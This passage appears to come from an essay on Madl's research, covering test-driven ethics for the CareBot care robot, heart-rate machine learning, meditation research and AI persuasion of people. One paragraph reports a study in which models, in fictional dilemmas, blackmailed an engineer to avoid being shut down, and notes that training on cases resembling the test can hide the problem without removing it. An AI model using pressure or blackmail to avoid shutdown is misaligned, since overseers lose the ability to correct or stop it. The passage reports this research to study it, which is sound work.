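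In their example, the robot detects a person falling. It passes the test if it immediately calls for help, checks for vital signs and injuries, and calls an ambulance if necessary. Later, the developers add an action that sends the robot to recharge when its battery runs low. When they rerun the old tests, the robot responds to the simulated fall by going to its charger instead of calling for help. The failed test shows them that the new action needs a constraint.

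This fault is realistic because nobody would think of recharging as a moral matter. But the fall test reveals it only if the simulated battery is low when the patient falls. Whoever wrote the test may have had no reason to include a low battery, because the robot did not yet react to one. The new version would pass with a full battery, and robots with the fault would go into people's homes. Developers would therefore also need to rerun old tests under the conditions that trigger each new action. Covering every combination of ten on-off conditions would take 1,024 versions of each test.

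A useful set of tests would have to be large, and Madl and Franklin suggest deriving it from legal cases. The idea comes from Peter Asaro, who had proposed the legal system as a practical starting point for robot ethics because it already deals with responsibility and does not depend on agreement among philosophers. They also point to the case studies in UNESCO's bioethics curriculum, on topics such as human dignity and the balance of benefit and harm. These cases would give the tests a source outside the development team. They could not be used as tests directly, however, because laws differ between countries, a lot of inconsiderate behaviour is legal, and somebody would still have to decide what a ruling about a nurse or a doctor implies for a robot that carries trays.

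The tests could also keep running after the robot goes into service. If any failed, because of a malfunction or something the robot had newly learned, a mechanism like a dead man's switch would turn it off at once. Shutting down immediately suits a robot that has started to do something dangerous, but not one that is supporting a patient halfway out of a chair or is the only means of calling an ambulance. In those cases it would be safer for the robot to finish supporting the patient, stop everything else and alert a human.

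### One decision in CareBot

CareBot is a partly implemented agent in a two-dimensional simulation much simpler than the towns in Madl's work on spatial memory. Its world contains patients, a kitchen, a medicine cabinet, a toilet, a power outlet, and items such as food, drinks and medication. CareBot can bring things to patients and alert caregivers if a patient shows no vital signs. It also has to recharge and avoid obstacles. The simulation supplies information directly to its simple visual and auditory sensors, so it needs no advanced recognition.

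Madl and Franklin follow one decision through the program. CareBot has arrived next to patient 2 with some food when patient 3 calls out.

Sensory memory copies the sights and sounds into buffers. Feature detectors activate the nodes for patient 2, the food and the call, and those above a threshold enter the workspace. Long-term memory can add relevant facts there, such as which medication a patient takes. One attention codelet forms a coalition from patient 2, CareBot's position next to this patient, and the goal of delivering the food. Another forms a coalition from the call and patient 3. The first coalition wins the competition and is broadcast. Procedural memory supplies the actions that fit, action selection picks handing over the food, and CareBot does so. If the call is a medical emergency, a special detector should give the second coalition much more activation, so that CareBot attends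 to patient 3 instead.

Madl and Franklin write that the first coalition would "presumably" win. They are explaining how the design should behave, and report no success rates or moral tests for CareBot. Little of the moral decision in this example takes place in the agent, because a designer has already decided that a life matters more than a meal and given the emergency detector enough weight to reflect this. The result also depends on whether the detector can tell an emergency from an ordinary call.

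In a harder case, Patient 2 has diabetes and has asked for a very sugary dessert. A sugar detector could activate "concern", which would lead CareBot to contact a caregiver or doctor instead of handing over the dessert. That person might explain the danger or suggest something else. If CareBot couldn't reach anyone, it would have to compare respecting the patient's wishes by handing over the dessert with protecting the patient's health by asking them to wait.

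This is the only real moral conflict in the example, and CareBot could not deal with it. The comparison needs deliberate decision-making, which LIDA's software did not yet have, although its predecessor IDA did. It also needs a more developed virtual window and knowledge of what sugar does to people with diabetes. Asking a human is a sensible workaround, but adults with diabetes are generally free to eat dessert, and some would object to a robot that calls the doctor about it.

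### Who decides what is acceptable

A developer who writes a test for the dessert case has to settle this conflict first. The patient, a worried daughter and the care home's lawyer might each write a different test, and the robot could pass any of them. Apart from pointing to the law, Madl and Franklin do not discuss who should choose the test. In his introduction, Trappl recommends that assistive robots follow the four principles of medical ethics: respect autonomy, do good, avoid harm and be fair. But in the dessert case, respecting autonomy and avoiding harm lead to opposite actions, and the principles are not ranked.

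Later proposals for test-driven ethics pay more attention to the question. In *Ethical Test Driven Development* (2020), Highstead, West and colleagues propose that philosophers turn ethical ideas into specific tests and programmers write code to pass them. The programmers send back questions about unclear tests, and the philosophers check the results for unforeseen consequences. Highstead and colleagues also suggest opening the tests to inspection, so that outsiders can see what the developers require of a machine. *Test-Driven Ethics for Machine Learning*, a 2024 opinion article in Communications of the ACM, recommends a similar approach for organisations and bases it on discourse ethics, in which norms are justified through discussion among the people they affect. For a care robot, that would mean involving patients and carers in writing the tests. This seems better than leaving the job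 to philosophers, because the robot's decisions affect the patients and carers.

Even a fair procedure won't produce one right answer to every case. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models, and found that 52 compare the models' judgements with a reference answer. They object that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems. They argue that evaluators should instead check whether a judgement falls within an acceptable range, whether the system can justify it, whether the system treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are understandable. Madl and Franklin's tests can check the first of these, since each test may list several acceptable outcomes. In the dessert case, the robot could pass either by handing over the dessert after a warning or by asking the patient to wait.

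### Outside the tested situations

Highstead and colleagues unintentionally show how passing tests can mislead. They built a small agent in ACT-R to handle the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill people unless somebody diverts it onto another track. At first the agent had no code, so the tram killed one person and the test failed. They then programmed it always to divert the tram, which passed until a test put somebody on the other track. Next they programmed it to steer the tram away from whichever track was occupied. Finally, when a test put five people on one track and one on the other, they programmed it to count the people and choose the track with fewer.

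By then the agent passed all the tests. But Highstead and colleagues point out that it would fail in a well-known variant, in which the only way to stop the tram is to push a large man off a bridge in front of it. Most people refuse to do this, but an agent that counts deaths would push him. Highstead and colleagues would add more tests, but the earlier passes gave no warning of this failure. They knew about the man on the bridge only because philosophers had been discussing him for decades, and care homes will produce situations that nobody has discussed.

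*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) argues that applying trolley problems to self-driving cars misunderstands what such dilemmas are for, with potentially catastrophic consequences. Madl and Franklin's fall test largely avoids this objection, because almost everybody agrees about what the robot should do and the test only checks whether the robot does it.

A simulated fall is still easier for a robot to handle than a real one, because CareBot's world contains little except things that matter to its tasks. A robot in a real bedroom would have to recognise that a shape behind the bed is a person who has fallen, and that a quiet "I'm all right" may not be true. Snoswell and colleagues found a similar limitation in nearly all the evaluations they surveyed, which present cases where somebody has already picked out the morally relevant facts. Only one gave a model a raw stream of information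 and left it to find those facts. The researchers compare the usual practice to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and grading it on the rest.

Snoswell and colleagues also found that models understand moral concepts far better than they act on them. In 2015 Madl and Franklin wrote that no machine came close to passing a Moral Turing Test, which a machine passes if observers who compare its behaviour with that of humans do not judge it less moral on average. Since then, people have rated some language models' moral reasoning as equal to or better than that of humans in particular contexts. This is progress, but the ratings concern judgements about cases and are weaker evidence of what a system will do when it has to act.

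The most direct evidence on whether good results carry over comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce models' misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes problems harder to detect without doing much to remove them.

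A very different set of examples, in which a person faces a dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice, worked better. Training on them reduced misbehaviour on the original test just as much with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader audit.

CareBot does not learn from examples in this way, so the result does not transfer directly. But programmers can make the same mistake by hand. If they see every test and fix each failure with a special case, the robot will eventually pass them all but may behave no better elsewhere. A simple precaution, which Madl and Franklin do not propose, would be to have other people write a second set of tests, keep these from the programmers, and use them only to check the finished robot. One advantage of LIDA here is that developers can see which coalition won a decision and which detectors contributed to it. They could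 check whether the robot called for help because it had recognised a fall or for some accidental reason.

Madl and Franklin could reply that they never offered the tests as proof of good character. They claim that rerunning them "reduces the risk" of spoiling previously acceptable behaviour, which is true and useful even if the tests cover only some situations. They describe LIDA as "still far from being" an adequate basis for human-like ethics, and hope their ideas might be a starting point for later research. They also expected shared tests to make it easier to compare machines in the same domain, but this has hardly happened yet. Dennis, Quan and Slavkovik reported in 2026 that the field still had no agreed standards for evaluating machine ethics.

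The stronger part of Madl and Franklin's reply is that they limit the robot's domain. The fewer things a robot can do, and the fewer places it works in, the less its designers have to rely on good behaviour carrying over from tested situations to new ones. CareBot can only fetch, carry and call somebody, so testing it is much more informative than testing Anthropic's models, which can write almost anything and use many kinds of software. Testing would be less informative for the full Care-O-Bot that Madl and Franklin have in mind, which might also help people stand, monitor their vital signs and control the electronics in their homes. These functions can interfere with each other, as recharging did with the response to a fall, so the tests would have to cover combinations of functions as well as each one separately.

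## Applied machine learning, meditation research and AI dialogue (2016–2026)

In 2016, the year of the doctorate, Madl also studied whether a minute of heartbeats is enough to detect heart disease. The time between beats varies constantly, and some patterns of variation are associated with disease. These patterns are cheap and painless to record, but doctors have not considered them accurate enough for clinical use.

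Madl (2016), in *Deep neural heart rate variability analysis*, fed the intervals between beats into a layer of simulated pacemaker cells, and the activity of these cells into an ordinary neural network. Each cell follows two equations:

v̇ = v − v³/3 − p₁wv + I

ẇ = p₂(v − p₃w)

Here v is the cell's voltage, w is a recovery variable that pulls the voltage back, I is the incoming signal, and the dots mean rates of change. Earlier researchers had adjusted such equations to imitate a real heart. Madl instead trained p₁, p₂ and p₃, along with the network's weights, to separate patients from healthy people as well as possible.

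The first test used recordings from 203 healthy people and 271 patients with narrowed coronary arteries. Combined with 23 traditional measures of heart rate variability, the model correctly identified 79 per cent of the patients and 92 per cent of the healthy people, compared with 70 and 76 per cent for the traditional measures alone. But the two groups came from separate collections of recordings, so the model may have learned other differences between the groups, such as age or medication.

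The second test is fairer, because all 1,172 people had come to an emergency department with chest pain. Of these, 96 were having a heart attack. The combined model caught 90 per cent of the heart attacks and cleared 87 per cent of the other patients, so it would miss about nine heart attacks and raise about 140 false alarms. The standard blood test, for a protein called troponin, caught 96 per cent and cleared 69 per cent, so it would miss about four and raise about 330. Missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm, so the blood test still looks safer, though the model takes only a minute.

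Madl reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.745 for the model, which is inconsistent with its other figures. This area measures how well a test separates two groups across all possible cut-offs. A test that detects 90.4 per cent of cases and correctly clears 87.2 per cent of non-cases must have an area of at least 0.904 × 0.872, or about 0.79. Madl may have calculated some figures per patient and others per one-minute segment. Madl calls the results preliminary.

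In 2017 Trapp, Madl and colleagues published *Safe Semi-Supervised Learning of Sum-Product Networks*. A sum-product network is a probability model made of layers of weighted sums and products, which keeps exact calculations fast. Semi-supervised learning uses a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. "Safe" here means that adding the unlabelled examples should not make the model worse than using the labelled ones alone. This matters in medicine, where recordings are often plentiful but confirmed diagnoses are expensive.

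Madl also did years of applied research at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, and at the consultancy McKinsey. Much of this work involved looking for clinically meaningful signals in large amounts of unstructured data. In a related 2021 paper in *Blood*, Nadarajah, Madl and colleagues used transparent AI to classify diseases from patients' whole genomes and transcriptomes (records of which genes are active). In 2022, Madl, Xu, Choudhury and Howard proposed "3A" ("Approximate, Adapt, Anonymize"), a framework for releasing data that others can use to train models while protecting the privacy of the people in it.

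### From meditation to decentering

Madl's next subject was stepping back from one's thoughts. Whether someone has done this is harder to check than whether they had a heart attack, which a hospital eventually finds out, because no blood test shows it.

In a 2024 article in *Scientific Reports*, Madl looked for neural markers of dereification in meditation, using EEG and personalised models of brain states. *Mechanics of Mindfulness* defines dereification as the extent to which people recognise thoughts and feelings as subjective processes rather than infallible representations of reality. For example, someone might think "I'm going to lose my job" and take this as fact. With more dereification, the same person would recognise it as a thought.

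Personalised models make sense here because EEG recordings differ a lot between people, so a pattern that marks a state in one person may mean little in another. But researchers using these models also have to show that a state found in one person's recordings corresponds to a state found in another's. A neural marker would still be useful, because questionnaires ask people whether they were absorbed in their thoughts, which is hard to judge for someone who was deeply absorbed.

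Dereification is closely related to decentering, though *Mechanics of Mindfulness* notes that they are not identical. Madl now measures decentering, among other things, in conversations with AI. Madl says a validation study of this measure, called Integrated Decentering, is under revision. The study builds on the 2024 article and combines behavioural, neural and longitudinal evidence from non-overlapping samples.

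Without a definitive test, it is reasonable to look for agreement between several imperfect methods. Using separate samples also makes it less likely that one unusual group of people produced all the results. But if each sample supplies only one kind of evidence, the study can't show that people whose writing scores high on decentering also have the neural marker. And a marker that works during meditation may not be very informative about someone typing to a chatbot.

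### Human Cognitive Autonomy in AI Interaction

In his current programme at OFAI, Human Autonomy in AI Dialogue, Madl studies when a conversation with AI supports people's ability to reflect and decide for themselves, and when it "captures, substitutes for, or weakens" that ability. He regards this as a part of AI safety separate from whether any single reply is accurate, harmless or appropriate.

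Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether his mother should move into a care home. The chatbot gives correct information about falls and costs and politely recommends the move, and he takes the advice. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with the reply, but the man may never have thought about what his mother wants, and he may turn to the chatbot sooner next time. The tests in Madl's care-robot design would not catch this because they check the machine's behaviour. The new programme studies what happens to the person's thinking.

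To study this, Madl measures three qualities in dialogue transcripts. The sentences in the table are invented examples of what the man might write.

| Measure | Definition | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrative complexity | Distinguishing several perspectives and connecting them | "A home is the only safe option." | "She'd be safer there but lonelier, so it depends on whether we can find someone for the nights." |
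| Intellectual humility | Recognising the limits of one's own knowledge | "I know what she'd want." | "I've never actually asked her." |
| Decentering | Stepping back from one's thoughts and ways of framing things | "I'm abandoning her." | "I keep telling myself I'm abandoning her." |

Psychologists have long scored integrative complexity by hand, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. A text gets 1 if it recognises only one perspective, 3 if it distinguishes several, 5 if it also connects them, and 7 if it fits them into a broader framework. Madl also draws on the work of Jane Loevinger and Susanne Cook-Greuter, who assessed adults' psychological development from how they completed unfinished sentences.

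Automatic scoring is less dependable. In *Enhancing Theory-Informed Dictionary Approaches with "Glass-box" Machine Learning*, Dobbrick, Jakob and colleagues examined automatic scoring of integrative complexity in social media comments. They note that word-list methods perform relatively poorly, especially when the lists ignore context and were not made for the kind of text being scored. Machine learning usually does better but is harder to interpret. Word lists might fail because "however" and "on the other hand" can appear in a rant, and people often describe an opposing view only to mock it.

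Even a perfect score would measure the structure of someone's reasoning, not its quality. A defence of a conspiracy theory can be very complex, while a statement as simple as "smoking causes cancer" is true. Chatbots add another problem because they often write in a balanced style. If the man copies the chatbot's pros and cons into his next message, his complexity score may rise even though he is thinking less. Researchers would therefore need to test people's reasoning later, without the AI. Madl's programme includes experiments on when the effects outlast the conversation, which could help distinguish copied phrasing from a real change in reasoning.

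### Complexity and changes of belief

The programme's main empirical result so far comes from a 2026 preprint, *Text-measured cognitive complexity predicts belief revision in AI persuasion*, in which Madl reanalysed 1,782 persuasion dialogues between people and AI. In a summary on OFAI's website, Madl reports that integrative complexity moderates belief revision in an inverted-U pattern, with beliefs changing most in dialogues of medium complexity and less at either end. "Safety-relevant adverse movement" occurred mainly in dialogues of low complexity. The summary gives no effect sizes, does not identify the source of the dialogues, and does not define "adverse movement", which presumably means a shift towards a false or harmful belief.

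The simplest equation for an inverted U is

change in belief = a + bC − cC²

where C is the complexity score and b and c are positive. The curve peaks at C = b/2c. With made-up values of a = 2, b = 4 and c = 0.5, the predicted change is 5.5 points at a complexity of 1, 10 points at 4, and 5.5 again at 7. One possible explanation is that people who see only one side of an issue find it hard to take in a counterargument, while those who see many sides have already considered it. But the same equation can also fit data in which change rises with complexity and then levels off. To show a real inverted U, a researcher has to check that change falls again at the top of the scale, where there are usually few texts to check.

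The two results are compatible, because low complexity can go with less change overall but more adverse change. Suppose 100 low-complexity dialogues produce 20 changes of belief, 12 of them for the worse, and 100 medium-complexity dialogues produce 50 changes, 5 of them for the worse. If the real data look like this, a developer who measures only how much a chatbot changes people's minds would overlook the greater risk of being misled in low-complexity dialogues.

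Madl writes of "low-IC dialogue contexts", which could mean that the person's messages were simple, the AI's were, or both. The distinction also matters in practice: if simplicity in the person's messages predicts adverse movement, some users may need more protection than others, and if simplicity in the AI's messages predicts it, developers could change how the AI argues.

### What a reanalysis can show about cause

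Nobody assigned people to a level of complexity, so those who wrote simply probably differed in other ways too. They may have been in a hurry, cared less about the topic, or held stronger views to begin with. Any of these could affect both how they wrote and how their beliefs changed. A reanalysis can adjust for these differences only where the original researchers recorded them.

The order of events is another problem. Someone who begins to have doubts halfway through a conversation may start writing "maybe" and "but then", so a score based on the whole transcript would partly reflect the change of belief it is supposed to predict. Scoring only what people wrote before the AI's first reply would avoid this.

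The preprint's title says that complexity "predicts" belief revision, which is a more cautious claim than the summary's "moderates". Moderation would mean that the effect of persuasion depends on complexity. Showing this requires a comparison group who talked to the AI about something else, because ratings change even when nobody is trying to change them. People who rate a belief at 98 out of 100 tend to give a slightly lower number the next time. If people with extreme ratings also write more simply, complexity will seem to affect persuasion even if it doesn't.

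Researchers could test the causal claim directly by asking a random half of the participants to write down the best case for the other side before talking to the AI, then comparing how many in each half moved in an adverse direction. The reanalysis helps show that such an experiment is worth running, but can't replace it.

### How AI changes people's minds

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, did run experiments of this kind on conspiracy beliefs. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. An AI model summarized their account in a single statement, and they rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that it was true. After discussing it with an AI that argued against it, they rated it again. Earlier studies had found unusually large drops in belief after such conversations, and Costello and colleagues wanted to know why.

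In the first experiment, with 1,290 people, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. They told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the exchange to others as a debate. In other versions, the AI aimed to inform rather than persuade, or wrote replies about half as long. None of these changes substantially reduced the effect, but telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning did, even though it still said that the theory was false. In the second experiment, with 903 people, a single tailored message worked about as well as a dialogue. The researchers ruled out ordinary drift in the ratings by using a control group who discussed topics such as cats and dogs.

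This is strong evidence that the arguments produce most of the effect, but it does not rule out an effect of the other features. Costello and colleagues sized the groups in the first experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of the effect, so they could easily have missed a reduction of a fifth.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a study of 955 people, the conversations reduced these beliefs even when participants thought they were talking to a human. Argyle et al. (2025) tested political messages and found that neither tailoring them to the reader nor letting the reader discuss them with the AI made them much more persuasive than a single generic message.

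The amount of information also seems to matter for policy questions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for the same positions on British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and researched them for about eight hours. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI shifted it by another 4.6 points. Among people who were initially opposed, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up in favour, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

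The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had since received coaching. They changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered more. The result is compatible with the finding that half-length replies work on conspiracy beliefs, because this restriction cut the replies to about a sixth of their length and added a long wait.

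The importance of facts is partly encouraging for Madl's programme. People who give up a conspiracy theory because they have seen good evidence against it are using their own reasoning, so this should not count as a loss of autonomy. How much people's beliefs change is therefore a poor measure of autonomy, since the same ten-point shift can come from understanding an argument or from giving in to it.

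But persuasion by facts also depends on which facts the AI selects. In the conspiracy studies, the AI argued against beliefs that were mostly false. On a disputed policy, an AI could list as many true facts for one side as for the other, and readers would have little chance of noticing what it had left out. Most people also won't check the claims in a reply of nearly 300 words.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people with a greater need for cognition, meaning a disposition to think hard, were less easily persuaded, by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation. Expertise in physics, logic or probability did not make people more resistant. This fits Madl's view that how people think matters separately from what they know. It fits the inverted U less well, because a steady decline would make the least reflective people the easiest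 to persuade, not those in the middle. The comparison is loose, since need for cognition is measured with a questionnaire and integrative complexity from a text. The questionnaire as a whole also predicted persuasion only weakly and inconsistently within single experiments.

### Receiver-side examinability

Madl's proposal for what developers should assess comes from *A receiver-side blind spot in AI safety*, a theoretical paper with Sara Lazar of Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard. The paper introduces "receiver-side examinability" as a second axis of AI safety, distinct from content compliance, which concerns whether a reply meets the standards for what an AI may say. Examinability, as the name suggests, concerns whether the person who receives the reply can examine it. Madl lists both this paper and the preprint on persuasion as under review.

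A reply can do well on content and badly on ease of examination, or the reverse. A false claim is easy to examine if it links to a page that refutes it. A correct recommendation with forty supporting facts may pass every content check and still contain more than anyone can examine in the minute they spend reading it. Current safety tests concentrate on content, so the proposal identifies a gap in them.

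It is less clear how to measure examinability. The same reply may be easy for a nurse to examine and impossible for a patient, so scoring the text alone won't be enough. Madl's three text measures don't solve this by themselves, because they describe how people reason in a dialogue, not whether they could have found a mistake in what the AI told them. A more direct test would put a few errors into otherwise good replies and count how many people notice them. Researchers could then vary how the AI presents its case, for instance by giving one argument at a time or stating its assumptions, and see whether people catch more errors.

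It is also unclear when examinability should matter. A parent who asks for the safe dose of a children's painkiller needs the right number quickly, and has good reason to rely on a trustworthy source. People depend on doctors, maps and timetables in much the same way without losing their autonomy. Madl wants AI systems to help people and "think with them, without thinking for them". That aim suits the decision about the care home better, because the answer depends on what the family values. An AI that treated every request like that would be tiresome, and people would probably switch to one that just answered. A workable standard would have to specify which decisions call for the person's own judgement, and users will often disagree with developers about that.
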